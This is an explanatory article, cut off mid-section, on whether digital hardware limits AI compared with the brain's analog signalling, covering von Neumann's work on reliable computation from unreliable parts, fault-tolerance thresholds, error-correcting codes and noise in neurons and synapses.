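# Does digital hardware limit artificial intelligence compared with the brain's analog hardware?

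## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Nearly all artificial intelligence (AI) runs on digital computers, which store text, pictures and numbers as rows of separate symbols, in practice 0s and 1s, and process them in separate steps. The human brain's nerve cells send brief electrical pulses, which somewhat resemble 1s, but the cells also respond to voltages and chemical concentrations that can rise or fall by any amount. People have compared brains with computers since the first electronic machines were built, and the mathematician John von Neumann did so at length in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Some later critics went further than von Neumann and concluded that digital hardware limits how intelligent a machine can be.

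The question is whether digital hardware prevents a machine from reaching human-level intelligence, meaning that it performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks. Whether such a machine could be conscious is a separate question.

### The claim and its four parts

The strongest version of the argument is that digital machines, which run on 0s and 1s, will break down, behave strangely or miss something essential before they match people. Each symbol in such a machine has one of two values, so a wrong symbol is completely wrong, and a long calculation carries the mistake into everything that depends on it. A brain is made of unreliable parts and works partly with graded quantities, and a slight disturbance usually has only a slight effect. On this view, intelligence in a messy world needs both this tolerance and the fine gradations that two-valued symbols leave out.

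Several writers contributed to this argument. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, supplied the part about brittleness. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he wrote that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". In Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006), he argued that evolution can proceed by small improvements because a small change in an organism's genes usually has a tiny effect or none, whereas a small change in a program too often causes a crash, and nobody learns anything from the crash.

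In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, the zoologist Thomas Ray answered the inventor Ray Kurzweil's proposal to copy the brain into a computer. Thomas Ray pointed to "alarming failure rates" in the most complex things people build, and doubted that anyone could manage software of hundreds of millions or billions of lines. He also argued that a "metallic" machine has quite different dynamics from the brain, where some signals are packets of molecules that arrive at one precise spot and others are gases and hormones that spread through the tissue or the blood. Edge's *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* makes a more sweeping claim. It suggests that digital computers may come to think only by first becoming analog ones.

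Kurzweil, in a 2005 chapter that *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints, listed the objections about software, failure rates and analog processing separately and gave each its own reply. That was sensible, because the argument bundles together at least four claims:

1. Digital parts fail catastrophically. One bad transistor or one wrong symbol can ruin a whole computation. The brain, by contrast, shows what engineers call graceful degradation: its performance falls gradually as damage grows.
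2. Complex software breaks. As programs grow, mistakes multiply faster than programmers can find them.
3. AI systems behave erratically. They solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, and their digital basis is to blame.
4. Discrete states cannot capture what continuous ones do. Something in the brain's graded signals is lost in any translation into 0s and 1s.

A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, operating systems crash whether or not graded signals matter to thought, so a crash is not evidence that such signals matter.

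### Digital and analog

A mercury thermometer is analog because the height of its column, which can stop at any point, stands for the temperature. A car's mechanical odometer is digital because its reading is a combination of wheel positions, with ten positions on each wheel. A wheel that sits slightly off-centre still shows the same digit. A slide rule is also analog, since it uses lengths to stand for numbers, while a sum written on paper is digital.

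Analog representation, in the usual sense, uses a continuously varying physical quantity, such as a height or a voltage, to stand for the quantity of interest. The thermometer's column is an example, because it can take any height within its range. Digital representation uses a limited set of separate states, such as the positions of the odometer's wheels, and ignores small deviations from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* likewise describes digital computers as working on strings of discrete, unambiguously distinguishable states.

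*How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022) illustrates the difference between analog and digital representation with voltages. An analog computer can hold the number 86 as 86 volts on a single circuit element. A digital computer holds it as the binary digits 01010110, with, say, five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. If every voltage drifts by half a volt, the analog machine holds 85.5 or 86.5, while the digital one still holds 86, because four and a half volts still counts as a 1. But if the digital element holding the leftmost 1, which is worth 64, fails and becomes a 0, the digital machine holds 22. Both sides of the dispute about reliability can therefore use this example to support their position.

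Analog and digital computers also solve problems differently. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a simple equation, dx/dt = −λx, which describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. On an analog computer, the engineer takes an integrator (a circuit that accumulates its input over time), multiplies its output by −λ and feeds the result back into its input. The voltage then falls along the solution curve by itself. A digital computer follows instructions to replace x with x − 0.01λx again and again, where 0.01 is the time step used in the paper's program. This produces a series of points close to the curve, and shorter steps bring them closer. The claim about discrete states depends on whether this approximation is good enough.

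Some philosophers object to equating "analog" with "continuous". The word comes from computing by analogy, according to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018). In *Analog and Digital* (1971), David Lewis imagined an analog computer that takes in the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms. The operator might set the resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, or by turning a switch that adds fixed one-ohm resistors one at a time. Lewis counts the machine as analog either way, even though the switch moves in steps. For him, a representation is digital when it uses the many combinations of a few elements that each take a few values, as an odometer does. Maley, in *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), supports Lewis with examples of twentieth-century analog computers that had discontinuous components. The objection is fair, but it matters little to the dispute about AI,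 because the critics of digital machines have continuous quantities in mind. A brain that was analog but worked in discrete steps would not support their argument.

### The same machine at different levels

No physical device is perfectly digital. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing defined discrete-state machines as those that jump from one definite state to another, then conceded that strictly speaking there are none: "Everything really moves continuously." A light switch passes through intermediate positions between off and on, but for most purposes people can ignore them. Turing called it a convenient fiction that the switch is always definitely on or definitely off.

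The transistors in a modern digital chip are analog devices used as switches. The current through a transistor varies smoothly with the voltage on its control terminal, and audio amplifiers depend on that. A digital chip drives each transistor to one end of its range or the other, so that it spends almost no time in between. Von Neumann made the same observation about the relays and vacuum tubes of 1948 and about nerve cells. He proposed calling a part all-or-none if it behaves that way under its normal operating conditions, even if it behaves differently under others.

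Discrete parts can in turn carry out a computation that is very nearly continuous. The important case is the neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

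The weights w are learned numbers that set the strength of each connection, and b is another learned number. Training starts with random weights and, over many examples, adjusts them slightly in whichever direction reduces the network's error. Large networks have billions of weights, and no programmer chooses them individually.

Mathematically, a neural network is a smooth or nearly smooth function, so a small enough change in an input or a weight changes the output only a little. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) classes neural networks as an analog model of computation, with continuous values although the time steps are discrete. But the chip that runs the network stores each of these values as 0s and 1s. An AI system is therefore continuous at the level of its voltages, discrete at the level of its symbols, and approximately continuous at the level of the function it computes. "AI is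 digital" is true at the level of symbols, and anyone who argues from it has to show why that level is the one that matters.

### Noise, precision and bits

Noise is uncontrolled fluctuation added to a signal. Von Neumann pointed out that, because of noise, any analog machine that multiplies two numbers produces their product plus a small unknown amount. Precision is the number of different values that can be reliably distinguished in a representation. In an analog device, noise determines the precision. If a voltage ranges from 0 to 100 and fluctuates by about 1, the device can distinguish roughly a hundred values, and further decimals in the reading are meaningless.

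Engineers usually give precision in bits, or binary digits. One bit distinguishes two values, two bits distinguish four, and n bits distinguish 2ⁿ, so a device with N distinguishable values has a precision of log₂N bits. A device with a hundred distinguishable values has between six and seven bits of precision, and one with a thousand has about ten. The same logarithm measures memory capacity. Turing gave the capacity of a wheel with three positions as about 1.6 bits and that of the Manchester computer of his day as about 165,000.

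Digital machines are also imprecise. The product of two ten-digit numbers has up to twenty digits, and a machine with room for only ten must drop the rest. Von Neumann treated this round-off error as the digital counterpart of noise. The same multiplication always gives the same error, so the error is not random, but it varies so irregularly from case to case that it can pass for random. It was also much smaller than the error in analog machines. In 1948, electrical analog devices were rarely much more precise than one part in 100, and mechanical ones reached one part in 10,000 or 100,000. A ten-digit machine rounded off at about one part in 10¹⁰, which is equivalent to about 33 bits of precision.

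Analog and digital machines differed even more in how hard it was to increase their precision. Von Neumann judged that a precision of one part in a thousand was easy for an analog machine of that time and one part in a million was impossible. Increasing a digital machine's precision from ten digits to eleven makes it about 10 per cent bigger.

### How a computer stores a weight

Computers usually store the weights of a neural network as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Just as −4,500 can be written −4.5 × 10³, a floating-point number has a sign, a fraction that gives its digits, and an exponent that gives its scale. The common 32-bit format spends one bit on the sign, eight on the exponent and 23 on the fraction. Apart from a few reserved patterns for zero, infinity and the like, the value is

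(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

where "1.fraction" is a binary number between 1 and 2.

A weight of 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its sign bit is 0 and its stored exponent is 124. A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes this weight by about 0.000000015, while flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to roughly 5 × 10³⁷. The effect of one wrong bit on a neural network therefore depends on which bit is wrong.

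Many AI systems store each weight in 16 bits or fewer. Storing a network's numbers with fewer bits is called quantization, and it saves memory and energy but reduces precision.

### Three ways to fail

"The computer got it wrong" can describe three different events. One is a component fault, which is an error in a physical part, such as a transistor, a memory cell or, in a brain, a neuron. For example, a stray particle can flip a bit in memory.

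A design fault is a mistake in a program or circuit design that is present even when every part works. Ray's list of failures includes the Pentium chip. Early versions, sold in the 1990s, got certain divisions wrong because a table inside the chip lacked some entries. The transistors worked and Intel had built every copy as designed, so every copy made the same mistakes.

A behavioural failure is a wrong or strange answer from a system whose parts and program work as built. When a chatbot invents a book title, the chip has usually done the arithmetic correctly and the code has run as written.

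A rough way to tell these three kinds of failure apart is to run the same program, with the same input, on a second machine. A component fault will normally disappear. A design fault will recur, and a programmer can in principle find and correct the faulty line or circuit. A behavioural failure can also recur, but there may be no faulty line to find, because the answer came from billions of learned weights. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since bad training could reasonably be called a design fault. The distinction is still useful because better components don't fix programming mistakes, and correct code doesn't stop a chatbot from making up books.

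The claim about catastrophic failure concerns component faults, the one about software concerns design faults, and the one about erratic AI concerns behavioural failures. The claim about discrete states, if true, applies even to a digital machine that is working perfectly.

### Three meanings of "limits"

The claim that digital hardware limits AI may mean that no digital machine, whatever its size or speed, could do a certain task even in principle. It may mean that the task is possible but impractical, because it would take more energy, equipment or time than anyone can supply. Or it may mean that a digital machine can do the task with practical resources, but makes errors too often or too unpredictably for people to trust it.

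Von Neumann remarked that formal logic deals only with whether a result can be reached in a finite number of steps, while anyone who builds a machine must also consider how many steps are needed and the small chance of failure at each. In current terms, Ulmann and colleagues distinguish what is possible from what is efficient. The Church–Turing thesis, applied to physical devices, concerns what any machine can compute at all, measured against the Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a digital computer. The extended thesis concerns what a machine can compute efficiently. It holds that a Turing machine can imitate any reasonable physical device with at most polynomial overhead, meaning that the extra resources needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task.

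The critics mean different things by a limit. Lanier's complaint in Cato Unbound is about software as people have written it so far, and he called curing its brittleness a hard problem that somebody might yet solve. Ray thought it impossible to copy a brain exactly in metal, but he accepted that raw computing power would reach the human level and left open whether a very unhuman intelligence might arise in digital machines. Kurzweil replied to the objection about analog processing that digital computation can simulate analog processes to any desired accuracy. If he is right, digital machines are not inherently unable to reproduce analog processes, but his reply leaves open what resources the simulation would need and how often it would go wrong.

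## How can a digital machine compute reliably with parts that fail?

People have worried that one faulty part can ruin a digital computation since the first electronic computers. In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann described a fast computer as carrying out perhaps a billion elementary steps in sequence. He estimated that in nearly 30 per cent of those steps, "any error can vitiate the result in its entirety". Radar and television sets also performed millions or billions of operations, but they mostly repeated similar steps and accumulated the results, so one error affected only a small part of the total.

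Von Neumann estimated that a typical problem might take 10¹² operations, so a part had to fail much less often than once in that many. Telephone engineers of the time considered a relay acceptable if it failed once in 10⁸ operations and excellent if once in 10⁹. A machine made of excellent relays would therefore make about a thousand errors on such a problem. He thought that engineers could make parts reliable enough, though with little margin.

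Von Neumann also saw that organisms and machines dealt with errors in opposite ways. A human nervous system goes through something like 10²⁰ nerve-cell firings in a lifetime and copes with malfunctions without significant outside help. It makes errors as harmless as possible and repairs the damage at leisure. Engineers designed computers to make every error conspicuous, so that they could find the faulty part and replace it at once. They did this because their method of finding a fault, repeatedly dividing the machine into sections and testing which one contained it, works only if there is a single fault. Von Neumann called their attitude "overcaution, generated by ignorance". Some of the brittleness he described therefore resulted from this maintenance policy rather than from the use of 0s and 1s.

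Computers are sensitive to errors partly because of their notation. A nerve signals pressure with identical pulses, perhaps 125 a second for a high pressure and 71 a second for a lower one, so a missing pulse hardly changes the reading. Computers use positional notation, in which a digit's value depends on its place. A number of about a million takes only 20 binary digits, where counting takes a million pulses, but an error in the leading digit changes the number by more than 500,000. Von Neumann concluded that, in general, notation that is safer from error is less efficient. The simplest remedy he mentioned was to keep positional notation and send every message several times. Three copies of a 20-digit number take 60 pulses, still far fewer than a million.

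The best argument for digital machines, from the same lecture, is that small fluctuations in the parts do not affect the digits as long as every part stays within its tolerance. Only the round-off error then remains. Von Neumann valued the digital procedure for this low noise, not for absolute reliability, which no real machine has.

### Signal restoration

Digital machines owe their low noise to signal restoration, which pushes a slightly wrong signal back to the nearest allowed state. Suppose again that five volts stands for 1 and zero volts for 0. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes in one or more such signals and puts out another according to a fixed rule. The simplest gate just repeats its input:

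1. A signal that should be 5 volts arrives at 4.5 volts because of noise.
2. The gate's transistors switch at about 2.5 volts. Since 4.5 is well above that, they switch fully, as they would at 5.
3. The transistors connect the output to the power supply, and the next gate receives a fresh 5 volts.

The half-volt error disappears because the input only determines which way the switch goes, while the output's energy comes from an independent source. Von Neumann defined a switching part, whether a relay, vacuum tube or neuron, by this property.

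An analog stage cannot correct a signal this way, because it has no fixed set of allowed values to return the signal to. If 4.5 volts arrives, 4.5 may be the correct value. An amplifier can strengthen a weak signal, but it strengthens the noise too and adds some of its own.

The difference between analog and digital chains grows with their length. Suppose each stage adds independent random noise with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of half a volt. In an analog chain the squares of these deviations add up, so the typical error after n stages is 0.5 × √n volts. After 100 stages it is 5 volts, as large as the whole range of the signal. In a chain of restoring gates, a stage passes on a wrong symbol only if its own noise exceeds the 2.5-volt margin. If the noise follows the normal bell curve, that happens about 3 times in 10 million, and the chance of any error in 100 stages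 is about 3 in 100,000. Halving the noise halves the analog error to 2.5 volts, but it cuts the digital chain's chance of an error to less than one in 10²¹. When a digital error does occur, however, it is a full 5 volts.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) found that noise also accumulates in a more brain-like analog scheme, where the fraction of active wires in a bundle of N wires represents a number between 0 and 1. Such a bundle can express a number to about one part in N, but each operation adds noise of about one part in √N. With 20,000 wires that is nearly 1 per cent, and after a moderate number of operations the results are "more likely to resemble a random sampling of numbers than mathematics". He left open the possibility that brains use analog methods, because the path from a sense organ through the brain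 to a muscle may cross only about ten connections between nerve cells, which gives noise little chance to build up.

Von Neumann also described a way to stabilize the analog scheme. A circuit can push the bundle back to the nearest of several levels, say 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The bundle can then no longer represent the values in between, so it becomes a digital device with eleven states.

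In some digital networks, restoration is provably exact. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) studies networks whose units add and subtract 0s and 1s and compare the whole-number result with a threshold. It proves, using a proof-checking program, that disturbances smaller than 0.5 leave the whole computation unchanged, however long it runs and whatever pattern the disturbances follow. For a small computer of nearly 42,000 units, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing any deviation in 1.66 million steps. When the standard deviation was 0.1, a simulated run failed after 143 bytes of output. The critics are right that the machine does not degrade gracefully, but with three copies of every unit, it produced its full output even at 0.25.

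### Faults that restoration cannot repair

A part can also output a clean but wrong symbol, and the next gate will then restore the wrong symbol. The 1952 lectures are mainly about faults of this kind. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), von Neumann guessed that machines could overcome such faults because animal brains reliably perform long chains of computation with noisy components.

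Von Neumann assumed that each part, at each operation, puts out the opposite of the correct value with a fixed probability ε, independently of everything else. He began with a memory cell that feeds its output back into its own input and so keeps repeating a stored 1. Let pₛ be the probability that the cell holds the 1 after s cycles. It will hold a 1 after the next cycle if it has the 1 and works, or has lost it and fails:

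pₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)pₛ + ε(1 − pₛ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides and repeating the step s times gives

pₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (p₀ − ½)

If the part fails once in 1,000 cycles, the cell has a 57 per cent chance of still being right after 1,000 cycles and a 50.002 per cent chance after 5,000. By then its content has almost no relation to what was stored. This is worse than a part that is wrong nearly every time, because an engineer could reverse that part's output.

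The obvious remedy is to run three copies and take the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then two or three of them are wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³

If three copies are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong 0.03 per cent of the time. But the gate that takes the vote can fail too, and so can any gate that checks it. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the old problem of who will watch the watchman.

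Von Neumann therefore included the voting gate's own failures. If it also fails with probability ε, the error after the vote is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeated voting preserves a signal only if it keeps the error rate away from ½, where the signal is pure chance. Near ½, a perfect vote multiplies the signal's remaining advantage over chance by 1.5. If the voting gate fails with probability ε, its failures multiply that advantage by 1 − 2ε. The signal therefore persists only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be less than 1/6. Below that limit the error rate settles at a steady level, about 10 per cent if the gates fail 8 per cent of the time, while above it every signal decays to chance. The error rate cannot fall below ε, because the final output comes from a gate that can itself fail.

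A working machine must meet a stricter limit because it has to compute as well as vote. One wrong input does no harm in a vote, since all three inputs should agree and the other two outvote it. The inputs to a computing gate may correctly differ, so one wrong input can make the output wrong. If the gate fails with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + 3η in the worst case. Von Neumann alternated voting and computing, so that each round of voting could remove at least as much error as the next computing step added. If voting reduces the error probability from η to η′, this requires ε + 3η′ ≤ η, which is possible only if ε is below 0.73 per cent.

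Von Neumann proved that a machine made of faulty parts can keep its errors under control, but he called his first construction impractical because each further step in the chain of computation roughly triples the number of parts. A chain of 160 steps, which was not unusual even then, would multiply the parts by 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which is somewhat more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

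### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second scheme, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle means 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active, 0 if at most 7 per cent are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each gate becomes N gates in parallel, each taking one wire from every input bundle. The result no longer depends on a single gate, so it can be more reliable than any individual gate.

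Errors still grow from one operation to the next. If 5 per cent of the wires are wrong in each of two input bundles, about 10 per cent may be wrong in the output. Each computing stage therefore needs a restoring stage after it. In the simplest version, the circuit splits each wire in three, shuffles the wires and feeds them in threes to majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires was active before this stage, about 3α² − 2α³ are active after it. A bundle with 10 per cent of its wires active drops to 2.8 per cent after one restoring stage and 0.2 per cent after a second, while a bundle at 90 per cent rises to 97.2 per cent after one. This is signal restoration again, applied to a bundle of wires instead of a voltage. Without the shuffling, the same wrong signals could keep reaching the same gates together, and the error could persist.

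Von Neumann's numerical examples use gates that fail once in 200 operations (ε = 0.005). These are very unreliable parts, since the scheme breaks down at a failure rate of 1.07 per cent. With bundles of 1,000 wires, the malfunction rate is about 3 per cent. It falls to two or three in 10 billion operations with bundles of 10,000, and to less than one in 10¹⁸ with bundles of 20,000.

He then considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it must perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations without a malfunction, which requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. Adding 25 per cent more wires to each bundle would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. But the scheme replaces each original gate with 3N gates, where N is the number of wires in a bundle, so the 2,500 tubes would become about 105 million. By comparison, the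 ENIAC, one of the two largest vacuum-tube machines of 1948, had about 20,000 switching parts and weighed 30 tons.

His other example was a nervous system with 10¹³ working parts, counting the endings of nerve cells as well as the cells. If each part acts ten times a second, each bundle needs about 28,000 wires to keep the whole system to one serious error in 10,000 years. That is only twice as many as in the computer. Von Neumann concluded that multiplexing was impractical with 1952 technology but not unreasonable for neurons, at least in terms of size. He had estimated in 1948 that a vacuum tube took up about a billion times the volume of a nerve cell, so a nervous system had room for thousands of spare parts where a machine built from tubes did not. He did not claim that brains use the scheme, and he noted that they seem to be partly analog.

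The figure of 14,000 applies to parts that fail once in 200 operations, not to digital hardware in general. An acceptable telephone relay already failed 500,000 times less often.

### How much failure is too much?

The limits of 0.73 and 1.07 per cent apply to von Neumann's constructions. Later mathematicians looked for limits that no construction could beat, and had most success with formulas, which are circuits in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Hajek and Weller (1991) proved that the exact limit for gates with three inputs is a failure probability of 1/6. Formulas can compute every logical function with an error probability safely below ½ if their gates fail less often than this, but not if they fail more often.

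Evans and Pippenger found that a circuit of two-input NAND gates can compute reliably only if each gate's error rate is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86 per cent. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and any logic circuit can be built from such gates. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that mixing in other kinds of two-input gate does not raise this limit. Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. The general result that Unger quotes for gates with an odd number of inputs gives a limit of about 23 per cent for five-input gates.

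The proofs of impossibility start from the fact that a gate with two or three inputs can combine only a little information at a time. A function of many inputs therefore needs a long chain of gates, and at least one input must pass through most of it. When noise exceeds the limit, each gate on average shrinks the difference that this input makes. After enough gates, nobody could tell from the output whether the input was 0 or 1. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) derives related limits for gates with more than two states.

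Engineers should not aim for the exact limits. The proofs reach them by having some errors cancel others, which works only if the failure rate is constant and precisely known. Evans and Pippenger point out that a formula tuned in this way may do worse if its gates fail less often than expected. Without assuming a constant, known rate, Hajek and Weller could only place the limit for three-input gates between 8.4 and 16.7 per cent. Unger conjectured, but did not prove, that the limit for two-input gates is the same in general circuits, where one gate can feed several others.

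Making a circuit reliable takes a moderate number of extra gate operations. *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (2025) reports that von Neumann and later researchers showed how to replace a circuit of volume V (roughly, the number of gate operations) with a fault-tolerant one whose volume grows as V log V. The overhead factor for a trillion operations is then only about twice that for a million. Hajek and Weller calculate that if gates fail once in 1,000 operations, it is enough for about 31 per cent of a circuit's layers to do nothing but correct errors. The true minimum may be much smaller, since the best lower bound they had was 0.2 per cent.

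In principle, a digital machine of any size can compute reliably even if each part fails a few per cent of the time, as long as the failures are independent.

### Error-correcting codes

Data that a machine only has to store or send needs much less redundancy. An error-correcting code adds check bits, which let the machine find and reverse a bit flip. Shannon drew the parallel with communication, where a well-coded message can be very reliable although each symbol is not. Sending three copies is the simplest such code, but it uses more bits than necessary.

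A better one arranges the data in a grid. Suppose that a memory has to store the four bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. It adds a check bit to each row and each column, chosen so that every row and column, with its check bit, contains an even number of 1s:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Column check** | 0 | 1 | |

If the 0 in row 1 flips to 1, row 1 and column 2 each contain three 1s. Both counts are odd, so the wrong bit must be where row 1 and column 2 cross, and the memory flips it back. If a check bit flips instead, only one row or one column has an odd count, and the data need no correction.

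This code uses eight bits in total to protect four bits of data, while three copies would use twelve. Larger grids need proportionally fewer check bits. A grid of 64 data bits needs only 16, or 25 per cent extra. If each bit flips with a probability of one in a million, the 64 bits alone would contain an error about 64 times in a million. With the check bits, a data error can go uncorrected only if at least two of the 80 bits flip, which happens about 3 times in a billion. For example, if a data bit and the check bit of its row both flip, only the column has an odd count, so the memory treats the column's check bit as the error and leaves the data bit wrong.

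Error-correcting codes can also protect a memory whose correcting circuits are unreliable. Gács recounts in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986) that Taylor designed such a memory in 1968. Its number of parts grows only in proportion to the number of bits it stores. Kuznetsov later extended the storage time so that it grows exponentially with the size of the memory.

All of this depends on the symbols being discrete. A count of 1s is either even or odd, so a mismatch means something has gone wrong. If the entries in the grid were noisy voltages, no sum would come out exactly right, and the checks could not distinguish a fault from ordinary noise.

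### What the proofs assume

Nearly all these results assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann called his version of the assumption unrealistic, since a part's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. A voltage drop or an overheated room can affect many parts at once, and even a small share of such faults can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose each of three copies fails once in 1,000 operations. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. If 1 per cent of the faults affect all three copies together, the majority is wrong about 13 times in a million.

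Some proofs don't require errors to be independent. Gács allows errors to depend on one another slightly, provided that for any k chosen places and times, the chance of errors at all of them is at most pᵏ, where p is small. Norton's half-unit margin holds for any pattern of disturbances, correlated or not, as long as each stays below the margin. But Norton shows that copying the units does not make a network more tolerant of systematic errors in its weights, because every copy is off in the same direction.

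Von Neumann's bundles also need an intricate web of wires, which he had to assume never failed. Gács objected that nobody can build such a web in three dimensions with wires of constant length, and that longer wires fail more often. Gács instead used a single row of identical cells, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. It is not enough for each cell to adopt the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, because a run of two or more wrong cells never shrinks. Gács therefore grouped the cells into blocks, the blocks into larger blocks and so on, with a program that constantly repairs this structure as errors damage it. Many researchers had conjectured that any such row must eventually lose all information about its starting state if every cell sometimes errs. Gács disproved this and showed that the row can carry out arbitrarily large computations. The proof covers temporary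 faults, after which a cell works normally again, but not permanent damage.

Keeping failure rates below the threshold is easier. Even a relay considered merely acceptable in 1948 failed about 700,000 times less often than von Neumann's strictest limit of 0.73 per cent. The difficulty in practice is the number of operations, because even very rare faults add up in an AI data center with many thousands of chips. A machine's design can also lower the threshold. Norton's method of copying units tolerates flipped outputs only below a certain rate, and that limit shrinks as units take in more inputs. For a computer with some 256-input units, the guaranteed limit is about 0.07 per cent. Splitting those units into eight-input ones would raise it to 2.3 per cent but require a few extra steps.

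Redundancy does not protect against a wrong design. Von Neumann's procedure starts from a circuit that would give the right answer if every part were perfect, and reproduces that circuit's behaviour with imperfect parts, so it also reproduces any mistake in the original circuit. Shannon listed errors in components, wiring and programming as things that could each turn a computer's output into gibberish, but majority voting helps only with errors that the copies do not share. Three early Pentium chips would all have given the same wrong answer to a division affected by their incomplete table, and a majority vote would not have corrected it.

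## Is the brain analog, and how well does it withstand faults?

Von Neumann knowingly simplified when he treated nerve cells as parts that either fire or stay silent. In the 1948 lecture, he called this a working hypothesis and warned that the question was not settled. Critics of digital machines rely on the brain's graded signals, which he left out, and on its tolerance for faults.

### One signal through a neuron

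A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. The axon meets the dendrites of other cells at synapses, junctions where a chemical transmitter usually carries the signal across a narrow gap. A signal passes through six stages:

1. **Input (continuous).** Transmitter from another cell opens channels in a dendrite. Charged particles flow through them and slightly change the voltage across the cell's membrane. The change can have any size within a range.
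2. **Summation (continuous).** The voltage changes spread towards the cell body, shrink on the way and combine with those from many other synapses.
3. **Threshold (discrete).** If the combined voltage at the cell body rises from about −70 millivolts to about −55, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts about a millisecond. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. **Transmission (discrete, with random timing).** Each stretch of the axon triggers the next and supplies fresh energy, so the spike stays the same height all the way. Its arrival time varies slightly, because the channels in the membrane open and close partly at random.
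5. **Release (random).** When the spike reaches a synapse, the axon may release a packet of transmitter or may release nothing.
6. **Response (continuous and random).** The packets differ in content and the receiving channels respond irregularly, so equal spikes produce unequal voltage changes in the next cell.

The axon restores a spike's height much as a logic gate restores a voltage. But the interval between two spikes can have any length above a minimum, and nothing restores it to one of a few allowed values.

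### Analog, digital or neither

Von Neumann described living organisms as "part digital and part analogy". In his example, the control of blood pressure, a nerve transmits the pressure as all-or-none pulses, which are digital. Further pulses make muscles contract, which changes blood flow, an analog process. The new pressure then acts on the nerve, and the signal becomes digital again. He found the same mixture inside a single neuron. A stimulus too weak to cause a spike produces a proportional response, and a somewhat stronger one produces a response that follows a more complicated but still continuous law.

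Some philosophers go further and classify the brain's computation as analog. Maley made this case in *Toward Analog Neural Computation* (2018), and later illustrated it with a moth hunted by bats. The louder the bat's call, the more often a nerve from the moth's ear fires. When the nerve fires slowly, the moth steers away from the sound, and when it fires rapidly, the moth makes sudden evasive moves, such as closing its wings completely. The firing rate represents loudness the way the height of a thermometer's column represents temperature, so Maley counts it as analog even though each spike is all-or-none.

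Gualtiero Piccinini argues in The Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021) that neural computation is usually neither digital nor analog. It isn't digital, because it depends on the frequency or exact timing of spikes, which are not features of digital signals. It isn't analog in his sense, because analog signals are continuous and neural signals consist mainly of spikes. He first developed this argument with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, and concluded that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation. But he accepts Maley's main conclusion under Maley's definition of "analog". So they disagree largely about what the word means, and both deny that the brain is a digital computer.

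The critics are right that voltages in dendrites and the frequency and timing of spikes are analog in the usual sense, although the spikes themselves are discrete pulses. How much the brain gains from continuous signals depends on their precision, which noise limits.

### How noisy are the signals?

In most accounts, the synapse is the largest source of noise. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) puts the probability that a spike releases any transmitter at 0.2 to 0.8 in the central nervous system, and experiments in living animals point to the low end. If ten spikes reach a cell at about the same time, typically between two and eight release transmitter, but any number from none to all ten can.

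A synapse often fails to release transmitter when a signal arrives, but much less often releases it without one. A release is therefore still evidence of a signal for the receiving cell, so the synapse is useful despite an error rate that would have made a telephone relay useless in 1948.

Connections that must not fail, such as those from nerves to muscles, have many unreliable release sites in parallel. Elsewhere, extra sites don't always make a connection much more reliable. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports data from hippocampal and cortical neurons in which the chance that no site responds is around 30 to 40 per cent, even for connections with up to ten sites.

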